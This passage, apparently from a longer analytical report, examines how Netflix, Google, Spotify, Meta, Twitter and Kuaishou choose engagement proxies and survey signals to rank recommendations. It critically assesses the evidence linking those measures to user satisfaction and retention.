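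Netflix responds by keeping the better model and revising the reward. The team forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, defines a new reward, retrains the recommender and runs an A/B test. This is sensible, but repeated attempts can produce a lucky result. If ten useless rewards each have a 2.5% chance of a significantly positive test, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass.

Pan and colleagues reason that satisfied members should stay, and they treat the metrics in A/B tests as measures of long-term satisfaction. Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, in *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction*, a summary of a Netflix talk, likewise offer A/B tests as proof of high satisfaction. Neither account compares these metrics with what members say in surveys.

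Several other platforms told Cunningham's workshop that at least one of their models for predicting answers to surveys about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Some of their other survey models did not, and the workshop's organizers knew of no clear public evidence on the question. Surveys about the whole service are harder to use because most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect.

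### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company should choose its proxy for retention by comparing experiments, as these invented results from four A/B tests show. Suppose that across members, staying has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of plays but only 0.3 with the number of series finished. An analyst who compared members would choose plays. The table shows what happened when the company changed its recommender.

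| Test | Change in plays | Change in series finished | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| 3 | −0.5% | +1.0% | +0.3% |
| 4 | +1.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% |

Across the tests, effects on retention had a correlation of −0.93 with effects on plays and 0.90 with effects on series finished. Keen members play more and stay longer, but the changes that produced the most extra plays didn't make people stay.

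Real tests also contain random error that the two metrics share, because both effects come from the same users. If both metrics have the same variance in their true effects, s, and the same variance in their random errors, e, then

observed correlation = (s × true correlation + e × correlation of errors) / (s + e)

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a paper by Google researchers, includes an artificial example in which the true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, while the measurement errors have a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The observed correlation is then about 0.53. With ten times as many users in each test, the error variance would fall to 0.002 and the observed correlation to 0.28. With a tenth as many, the observed correlation would rise to 0.68. As tests get smaller, it approaches 0.7, which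 is roughly the correlation between the two metrics across users, so an analyst who relies on small tests may choose the same proxy as one who never looked at experiments.

The error can even make a harmful proxy look useful. If the true correlation in the Google example were −0.2, as it might be for clickbait, the observed correlation would still be +0.40.

Bibaut and colleagues found this inflation in 96 comparisons from Netflix tests. When they cut each test down to 1 million users, the slope relating short-term to long-term effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction estimates the random error from data on individual users and subtracts it. In the Google example, the observed covariance is 0.016, of which 0.014 is error, and the observed variance is 0.03, of which 0.02 is error. Subtracting the error leaves a covariance of 0.002 and a variance of 0.01, and dividing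 the first by the second gives the true correlation of 0.2. On the Netflix data, the correction removed about 63% of the bias.

Netflix used this method to build a new proxy from several simpler metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company checked it on 123 past A/B tests, mostly by estimating how much the long-term metric would have gained if Netflix had launched the changes each proxy favored. The new proxy did better than the old one, and Netflix later calculated it for 257 tests.

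A proxy that agrees well with retention may still be useless if it is too noisy. The Google paper combines the two considerations in one formula:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + e/s)

Here s and e refer to the proxy's own effects and errors. Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-term outcome but nine times as much error as signal, which gives it a quality of 0.25. Another has a true correlation of 0.5 and equal amounts of error and signal, so its quality is 0.35 and it is the better choice. In tests with 100 times as many users, the qualities would be 0.77 and 0.50, and the first proxy would be better. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines the proxy with the long-term metric itself, in proportions that depend on how good the proxy is and how large the test is.

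Google's researchers applied their formula to 307 tests of a recommender. One candidate proxy usually agreed with the long-term outcome but gave a significant result in only 6% of tests. Another gave significant results in 37% of tests but agreed much less well. Their best combination had a quality of 0.30. Under the paper's assumption that effects follow bell curves centered on zero, a proxy of that quality moves in the same direction as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A carefully chosen proxy can therefore predict the effect of any one change poorly, although many of the errors would involve effects too small to matter, and teams usually act only on significant results.

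### Google rewards variety and return visits

Wang and colleagues chose their proxies by looking for early behavior that distinguished occasional visitors who later became frequent ones, then tested the proxies in experiments. Over time, these users explored more topics but also concentrated more on a few favorites. The share of items they watched or read for a long time, or nearly to the end, rose from under 20% to 46%.

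A model using patterns in people's first month of activity scored a randomly chosen future frequent visitor above a randomly chosen other visitor 69% of the time. Within groups of people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, that fell to between 57% and 63%. Much of the model's accuracy therefore came from the fact that active people tend to become more active. The variety of topics and how soon people came back to the home page remained useful predictors in most groups.

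The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is low when one topic dominates and rises as consumption spreads over more topics:

D = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of items from topic i over two weeks. The new reward multiplied the old one by e^(5 × change in D). Suppose someone has watched eight cooking videos and two about cycling. A video on a new topic, such as astronomy, would raise D from 0.50 to 0.76 and multiply the reward by about 3.7. A ninth cooking video would multiply it by about 0.9.

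In live tests, this reward raised a measure of overall enjoyment and an estimate of long-term visiting, and both gains grew over time. These results are stronger evidence than Spotify's finding that people with varied tastes were more likely to stay, because Google changed the recommendations and compared randomly chosen groups. But Wang and colleagues don't define the enjoyment measure, so it may not involve surveys.

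Their other reward counted a recommendation 11 times as much if the user consumed it and soon returned to the home page for something else that held their attention. Visits rose, mainly among people who had been visiting rarely, and so did the number of "satisfied consumptions", which the researchers also leave undefined. They assume that people return more often when their experience improves, but people also return more often when checking the site becomes a reflex, and this reward would encourage either. It excludes return visits in which nothing holds the user's attention, but it could still encourage a habit the user regrets.

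Netflix values variety too. In the viewing model that Kellogg Insight describes, the company's current recommender produced more varied viewing than random suggestions, a list of the most popular titles, or a method similar to the Netflix Prize winner. Moderately popular titles with a strong niche gained most from recommendations, while hits needed little help. Guy Aridor of Northwestern University, one of the researchers, says studies of other platforms link varied viewing to good long-run outcomes for consumers.

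The study isn't independent, since Aridor wrote it with Netflix staff. It estimates what people would have watched under other systems, but not how satisfied they would have been.

### Spotify predicts listening habits

Maystre and colleagues took a narrower approach for podcasts on Spotify. Instead of predicting whether someone would keep using the app, they predicted how much that person would go on listening to the recommended show. They call this the show's "stickiness". In simplified form, the long-term value of a recommendation is

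value = chance of trying the show × (expected later listening if tried − expected later listening otherwise)

Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of trying a comedy show and an 8% chance of trying a history show. Trying the comedy would add an average of 30 minutes of listening over the next 60 days, while trying the history show would add 200. The expected gain is 6 minutes for the comedy and 16 for the history show, so the system recommends the history show. Ranking by the chance of a first listen would put the comedy first. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with.

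The stickiness model can learn from past listeners, so Spotify doesn't have to wait 60 days to judge each new recommendation. Looking at one show at a time also reduces noise. In illustrative experiments, the method needed as little as 1/120,000 of the data a more general approach required.

In one A/B test, it increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. Some of this may have replaced other listening, but a larger test also found significant improvements across the whole app.

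The system is explicitly designed to help people form listening habits, on the theory that these habits satisfy them over the long term. This is plausible for podcasts, since someone who plays a new episode every week for two months has chosen the show repeatedly. But the evidence for the theory is that people listened more, and no survey measured whether they were glad of the habit.

### Fewer notifications and more use

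Notifications can bring people back to a service without making it better, so they are a good test of whether more use means more satisfaction. Pinterest ran an experiment for over a year with badges, the small markers on an app's icon that prompt people to open it. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges raised daily users by 7% soon after launch, and that the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Pinterest therefore raised retention without improving what people found in the app, and nothing in the result suggests that they were more satisfied.

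Facebook tried the opposite by filtering out irrelevant notifications in a test that also lasted more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. In the title of their own account, Facebook's analysts credit fewer notifications with raising both user satisfaction and app usage. Sigerson and colleagues cite that account but don't say how large either gain was or how Facebook measured satisfaction.

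Use recovered after many notifications were removed, which suggests that it did not depend only on them. One explanation is that people start to ignore an app's notifications when most are irrelevant, and pay attention again when the rest are worth opening. If so, the lost visits would show up at once, but the benefit would take months to appear. A team relying on a typical two-week test would have rejected the change.

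Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since reduced notifications on Instagram. Meta (2022) describes switching from predicting who will click on a notification to predicting whose behavior it will change. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of opening Instagram today with or without a notification, and Ben has a 20% chance without one and 35% with one. Ana may be more likely to click, but only Ben is more likely to open Instagram because of a notification. The new method substantially reduced the number of notifications without lowering engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that making notifications more varied reduced their number again and raised engagement rates. A higher rate is weaker evidence than steady total use, since dropping the least interesting notifications would raise the rate even if nobody behaved differently.

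When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, those users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items after a month. After two years they were less active than everyone else. Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months might not have been long enough to see a reversal like Facebook's, and the known exceptions often involve content quality.

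### Netflix's "quality" metric

Netflix stopped publishing regular subscriber numbers in 2025, and StreamTV Insider (2026) reports that it then put more emphasis on engagement as a sign of how much members value the service. Its executives said that not all engagement is equal. In April 2026 the company told investors that its "primary internal quality engagement metric" had reached a record in the first quarter, helped by video podcasts and the World Baseball Classic.

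Netflix doesn't appear to have published how it calculates this metric. Apptopia, a data company, offers a guess in *Netflix's Primary Internal Quality Engagement Metric Might Just Be Time Spent* (2026). It estimates that people who opened Netflix's mobile app spent an average of 77.1 minutes a day in it that quarter, also a record and about 14% more than a year earlier. But two records in the same quarter can't show that the metrics are the same, because a measure of quality could easily rise along with viewing. YouTube's valued watchtime, for example, would rise if people watched more and liked it equally well. Apptopia's figure also covers only mobile use.

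Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) acknowledges that the company had used engagement as "shorthand" for the value members get, and says that quality and variety matter as well as time. *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) says that Netflix measures the quality of viewing as well as the quantity. Neither document explains whether quality means what members report, whether they finish what they start, or how well their viewing predicts retention.

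The difference matters more as Netflix sells more advertising. Netflix expects about $3 billion from ads in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, out of total revenue of about $51 billion. Subscriptions still bring in most revenue, so the case that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt made for retention largely holds. But for members who see ads, Netflix also has an incentive to increase viewing hours for their own sake. Netflix plans to publish its viewing reports only once a year from 2027, according to Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* (2026), so outsiders will have less viewing data to compare with the company's claims.

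## Researchers test engagement ranking against what users say they want, 2021 to 2026

People outside the companies can't see the survey answers or experiments behind a claim like Netflix's about quality, so some have built their own tests. Mozilla used a browser extension to study YouTube's buttons. Milli, Carroll and colleagues also used an extension, to check whether Twitter's feed showed people the tweets they said they wanted (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Researchers in this field use "revealed preferences" for what people do and "stated preferences" for what they say they want.

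### Twitter's feed and the tweets people wanted

In early 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as a retweet, a reply or a pause of at least two minutes. That February, 806 American users let the researchers' extension collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them, while covering the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They then showed both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this]?" Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines. The table uses the totals from Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the study.

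| Tweets | Timeline | Yes | Indifferent | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Latest first | 62.6% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| All | Twitter's ranking | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Political | Latest first | 59.8% | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Political | Twitter's ranking | 55.7% | 22.4% | 22.0% |

Across all tweets, Twitter's ranking did better than showing the latest ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, it did worse by 0.18 standard deviations. Both timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the ranking must have done better on other subjects.

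The two kinds of feed differ much more in engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures for a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Those users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, so the ranked feed got people to look at about 61% more. If the shares in the table applied to the whole day, people with the ranked feed would see 67% more tweets they wanted, but also 60% more they didn't want. They would see 50% more political tweets they wanted and more than twice as many they didn't want. Whether this makes people better off depends on what else they would have done with the time, which the survey didn't cover.

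The researchers paid people to rate every tweet, which avoided the very low response rates of Google's surveys. But the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about 20 tweets one by one differs from scrolling past them.

It's also unclear whether the ranked timeline reflected predicted engagement alone. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, wrote about 8% of the tweets in it, but less than 1% of those in the chronological timeline. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied.

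### Ranking by the answers themselves

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by people's answers. They scored each tweet in a person's two timelines 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

The drop in hostility came mostly from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. As a side effect, people who got the feed they asked for would see less of what their opponents think.

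The researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets at random, and there must have been many ties. The two timelines shared 2.35 tweets on average, leaving about 18 distinct tweets per person. If people wanted 64% of these, the average person said "yes" to 11 or 12, more than the feed could hold. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. Much of the side effect therefore came from how the researchers broke ties.

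The simulation used actual answers, but a platform has to predict nearly all of them. One platform told the workshop of Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If answers follow a bell curve, using the actual answers to keep the better half of a large set of posts would raise the average answer by 0.8 standard deviations, while using such predictions would raise it by only 0.16. But a platform has many more posts to choose from, and keeping the top 2% by the same predictions would raise the average by about 0.48 standard deviations.

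### What people ideally want to read

Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted without distinguishing between tastes and ideals. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested the two separately in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first had 898 people look at posts about 52 news articles and rate how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each one. They then used these ratings to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

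In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The system then recommended one of ten other articles to each person. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to receive the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

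Participants could choose the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. All of them then had to read the recommended article, so that differences in who clicked would not skew the comparison of reactions. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. All answers except the choice and the price are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
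|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Clicks matched readers' answers about enjoyment but not their answers about benefit. A platform surveying the same readers about the same articles would conclude that engagement and satisfaction had risen together if it asked "Did you enjoy this?" and the opposite if it asked "Was this worth your time?" The results were similar whether or not people had chosen the recommended article.

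On a real service, people who don't click on an article get no benefit from it. The ideal recommendations attracted 23% fewer readers, so each reading would have to provide 30% more benefit (52 divided by 40) to match the total. A seven-point scale can't show whether it did, because a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much benefit as a score of 2.

The design probably also exaggerates the difference. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. The ideal model was also better at picking articles that matched the preference it was built on. On the training data, its picks beat the actual model's by 15 points out of 100 on ideal preference, while the actual model's picks led by only 4 points on actual preference. A company with years of click data could build a much stronger model of actual preferences, and the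 gap in clicks and enjoyment might then be wider.

### When longer sessions mean more or less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest seems to love chips, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume they wanted more.

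In their model, the deliberate side wants another item with probability q, and the impulsive side goes on regardless with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". Each item is worth v on average until the deliberate side has had enough and nothing after that, but it always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

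The first term in each equation covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the rest. When deliberating, the user knows all this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts five items and the benefit is 10. If the platform adds videos that stay interesting for longer, q rises to 0.9, sessions double to ten items and the benefit rises to 20. If it instead adds videos that are harder to stop watching, p rises to 0.83 and q stays at 0.8. Sessions again double to ten items, but the user wanted only five of them, and the benefit falls from 10 to 5. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length, just as it couldn't separate value from pull by watch time alone in the W = V + C example.

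If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until they reach 15 items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user quits altogether. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. In the model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit, so platforms have a reason to track visits as well as time.

Longer sessions can also be a poor sign of benefit when users aren't acting on impulse. If q is 0.9 but v is only 1.5, sessions again last ten items and the benefit is 5. This could describe a series of instructional videos that takes an hour to teach what a better one covers in five minutes. The user willingly watches it all because that's still better than not learning the skill. According to the paper, whenever the content that maximizes engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more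 moreish or keeps them interested for longer at a lower value per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit.

The paper suggests using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in, such as by asking people how they felt about sessions of different lengths. In the model, if p is greater than q, the benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer. With the numbers for the moreish feed, though, the benefit rises until about 25 items, and only a few percent of sessions last that long. A platform that surveyed people after ordinary sessions would find that longer ones were better, even though the change to the feed had halved the average benefit.

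Two other checks in the paper would catch this problem. One is to test whether changes that raise engagement lower the survey scores. The other is to ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. Users of the moreish feed would say they had wanted to spend half as much time as they did.

The model is theoretical and not based on data, and it assumes that users are unusually good at predicting how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who keeps underestimating the pull of a feed might never quit.

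### What platform staff reported about quality

Platforms often adjust their rankings with quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it. Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence on these scores at a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. The scores may come from paid raters, models trained on their ratings or simple rules. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has checked how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. Several platforms also look at whether a post appeals to different kinds of people. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that only one side engaged with.

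Participants generally believed that many quality scores raise long-term retention when a platform uses them in its ranking. The public evidence for this is thinner. It comes mainly from two cases, YouTube's tabloid videos and Facebook's removal of its quality rules, in which the lower-quality feed did better only at first.

A separate quality score adds information when quality and engagement conflict, and many participants had found that they do. Facebook found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was among the 1% to 2% with the widest reach. Participants said the conflict was strongest for sharing, and several found it stronger for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter, where the ranking of political tweets fell short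 of what users wanted.

Measuring this conflict is hard because analysts see engagement only for posts that the feed has shown. If a feed ranks by engagement and quality together, a poor post is shown only if its predicted engagement is high. The poor posts shown will then look unusually engaging, even if quality and engagement are unrelated across all available posts.

A chronological feed would not necessarily be better. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users one in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual ranking had also been filtering for quality.

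Signals of dislike may be more promising. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on small negative actions, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Ranking with its predictions raised answers on whether posts were "worth your time" by 3.3%. Satisfaction with the service as a whole is much harder to change. In a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%, and in 2019 even changes that large had barely significant or insignificant effects on satisfaction with the feed.

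### Re-ranking three real feeds for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent outside test. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied between September 2024 and February 2025. They designed the alternatives mainly to reduce political hostility. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. Two replaced some political posts, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources on topics that matched the person's interests.

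On average, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible one for time spent. The researchers conclude that a platform can't assume a change made for other reasons will reduce engagement.

The surveys included four questions about people's experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks. People reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from adding news (0.068) and adding posts that challenged political stereotypes (0.064). Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones had no significant effect.

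The reported drop in experience combines X, Facebook and Reddit, so it doesn't show that engagement and satisfaction moved in opposite directions on X. The drop might have come from Facebook or Reddit. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and fewer than half of the participants answered the last survey.

The experiment still shows that a feed can be better by experts' standards but less satisfying to the people who use it. The extra news came from sources that experts rate as reliable, and people reported a worse experience with it. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, and that posts from accounts people don't follow may have pushed out posts they valued.

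### Are stated preferences just aspirations?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people can say they want something without having to act on it. Netflix's engineers made the same argument when they called star ratings "aspirational". On this view, a feed based on what users say they want would be full of things they admire but don't want to look at.

Some of the evidence fits. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. In the six-month experiment, participants who got more reliable news liked their feeds less, although they hadn't asked for more reliable news. Readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed their "ideal" articles less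 than the other articles.

People felt better off after reading the ideal articles, however, and thought their time better spent. If their ideal preferences were only for show, they should have regretted reading the articles, so this is the strongest evidence against the aspirational reply. It isn't conclusive, because the answers people gave after reading may be aspirational too. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also think they ought to feel better for having done so. The higher price people said they would pay isn't conclusive either, since nobody had to pay it.

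The Twitter audit offers another way to check whether people answer surveys to look good or to match their ideals. People who do should reject hostile tweets whoever the target is. In Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side didn't. The answers therefore look more like ordinary partisan taste than idealism. The survey asked people what they wanted to see on Twitter, which may invite less idealism than asking what they would "ideally" read.

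Kim and colleagues asked 20 participants to arrange a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. But the researchers had excluded people whose behavior matched their stated wishes, and people may be biased toward a feed they made themselves.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) had people compare a baseline feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. Feeds based on a structured form did no better than the baseline, with 33% preferring them and 28% preferring the baseline. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a feed they prefer, but the result depends on how they are asked.

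If what people say they want is aspirational, they should also drift away from a feed that gives it to them. Khambatta and colleagues asked readers whether they would use the service again, but didn't track whether they did. Staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that whether predicted survey answers correlate with retention depends on the question's wording and how the platform defines retention.

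## Short-video platforms train their rankers on survey answers, 2024 to 2026

Meta, TikTok and the Chinese app Kuaishou have all described short-video rankers that learn from survey answers. Each company asks some viewers about a single video, trains a model to predict what other viewers would have answered, and uses the model in ranking. The questions and the rules for when viewers see them differ by company.

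### Asking about interests on Facebook Reels

Meta's survey asks Facebook Reels viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta said in January 2026 that models trained only on likes, shares and watch time tend to recommend videos that do well in the short term but miss people's lasting interests. A good match depends on a video's sound, mood and production style as well as its topic.

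Meta shows the survey question in randomly selected viewing sessions each day and weights the answers to correct for nonresponse bias. It used the answers to check its existing rules for inferring people's interests and to train a replacement.

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
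| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta doesn't say how many videos matched viewers' interests, but the other figures imply it:

share that matched = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

Both columns give a match rate of about 39%. A rule that never predicted a match would therefore have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so 48.3% was modestly better than chance.

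Meta's survey model is a small layer on top of the main ranker, and its inputs include the ranker's existing predictions of what a viewer will do. Some of the information about viewers' interests was therefore probably in the engagement data already, and Meta used the survey answers to learn how to combine it. Meta modestly boosts videos if the model predicts high interest and demotes them if it predicts low interest. It also uses the model earlier in the process to find candidate videos that fit each person's interests.

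### Three questions and the next day's return

Other researchers at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (2026). They collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The first question asked about interests in the same words as the survey on Reels, and the second asked, "Was this video worth your time?" The third, which they call Retentive Relevance, asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Before launching the third question, they interviewed eight people, and seven could consistently tell it apart from the other two.

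Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests. Intent to return was more closely related to time well spent for videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects, and to interest for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion.

The researchers also measured the mutual information between intent to return and each engagement signal they tested. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. It was below 0.15 for every signal, which they take as evidence that the survey adds new information.

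That limit is looser than it looks. If two variables follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, their mutual information is

−½ · log(1 − r²)

A mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 with natural logarithms, or 0.43 with logarithms to base 2, and the paper doesn't specify which it uses. Rare actions also have low mutual information with everything. If viewers like only 2% of videos, the mutual information between likes and any survey answer can't exceed 0.14 bits. So the figures rule out a very close match between intent and any common action, but they don't rule out a useful relationship.

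The team then tested whether each answer helped predict if a user would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model already used 28 days of the user's history, that day's activity, details of the video and some demographic information.

| Information | Correct, all users | Correct, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Baseline and intent to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
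| Baseline and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline and interest | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether surveys about individual items predict retention. Meta's surveys provide some, and they suggest that it depends heavily on what the survey asks. A question about returning unsurprisingly predicts returning best, but five percentage points is a large gain from one answer about one video. Meta ran the three surveys separately but the paper gives only one baseline, so differences between the groups of respondents could account for part of the gap.

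The table also shows only agreement across users, which can differ from agreement across experiments. A measure that poorly predicts which users will return can still be a good guide to which changes make people return. Interest answers added practically nothing to these predictions, but Meta reports, without giving a figure, that ranking by predicted interest improved retention on its platform.

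### Boosts and demotions

To use intent in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely". They left out neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. Its inputs include predicted engagement, past behavior, facts about the video and signs of dislike. The final score is

score = old score + α · [p > 0.76] − β · [p < 0.38] · (0.38 − p)

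Here p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The team can adjust α and β.

In an invented example, α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. Video A has an old score of 0.62 and a p of 0.18, so it loses 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and ends at 0.52. Video B has an old score of 0.55 and a p of 0.80, so it gains 0.05 and ends at 0.60. Video C has an old score of 0.58 and a p of 0.60, so its score stays at 0.58. The ranking changes from A, C, B to B, C, A.

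The team chose the thresholds based on how often the model was right. About 80% of predictions above 0.76 were correct, compared with 60% of those below 0.38. Two in five demoted videos would therefore have received a positive answer, if neutral answers don't count. The formula reduces the effect of these errors because the penalty starts at zero and grows as p falls. The boost is fixed, so a video with a p of 0.77 gets all of it and one at 0.75 gets none.

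The preprint *Retentive Relevance* (2025) says that the information in the survey "cannot be inferred from observed engagement alone". The published paper says only that engagement doesn't fully capture it. The published claim is safer because the ranker has to infer intent for nearly every video, partly from predicted engagement.

### Kuaishou and TikTok

Kuaishou asks users a more direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *SAQRec*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Shi and colleagues at Kuaishou and Renmin University, describes an early system that used the answers. The researchers trained a model on the "yes" and "no" responses, using inverse-propensity weighting as Google had, then used its predictions to fill in missing answers. The recommender learned from these predictions as well as from clicks. It also sorted each person's past clicks into nine levels of predicted satisfaction,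 so it could treat a video someone had merely opened differently from one they had probably enjoyed.

A later system, EASQ, learns from new answers as they arrive. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. The survey now has a third option, "uncertain". Kuaishou shows the survey on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of surveys, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. If a single network were trained on all the data together, those answers would have almost no influence on it.

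EASQ therefore gives them a separate route through the network. A layer of the main ranker multiplies its input x by a large matrix W₀, and EASQ adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

This is low-rank adaptation, a method for adjusting a large model by training relatively few numbers. If W₀ had 512 rows and 512 columns, it would contain 262,144 numbers. With A and B each 8 numbers wide, the correction would need only 8,192. Errors in predicting behavior adjust W₀ but not A or B, and errors in predicting survey answers adjust A and B but not W₀. The few survey answers therefore can't disrupt the main ranker, and the much larger volume of behavioral data can't overwrite what the network learned from the surveys. When Li and colleagues removed this route, performance fell more than when they removed any other part.

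The main ranker also learns from pairs of videos, one with a better survey answer than the other. EASQ adapts a method from the training of language models, direct preference optimization, which minimizes

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (log(m⁺/m⁻) − log(s⁺/s⁻)))

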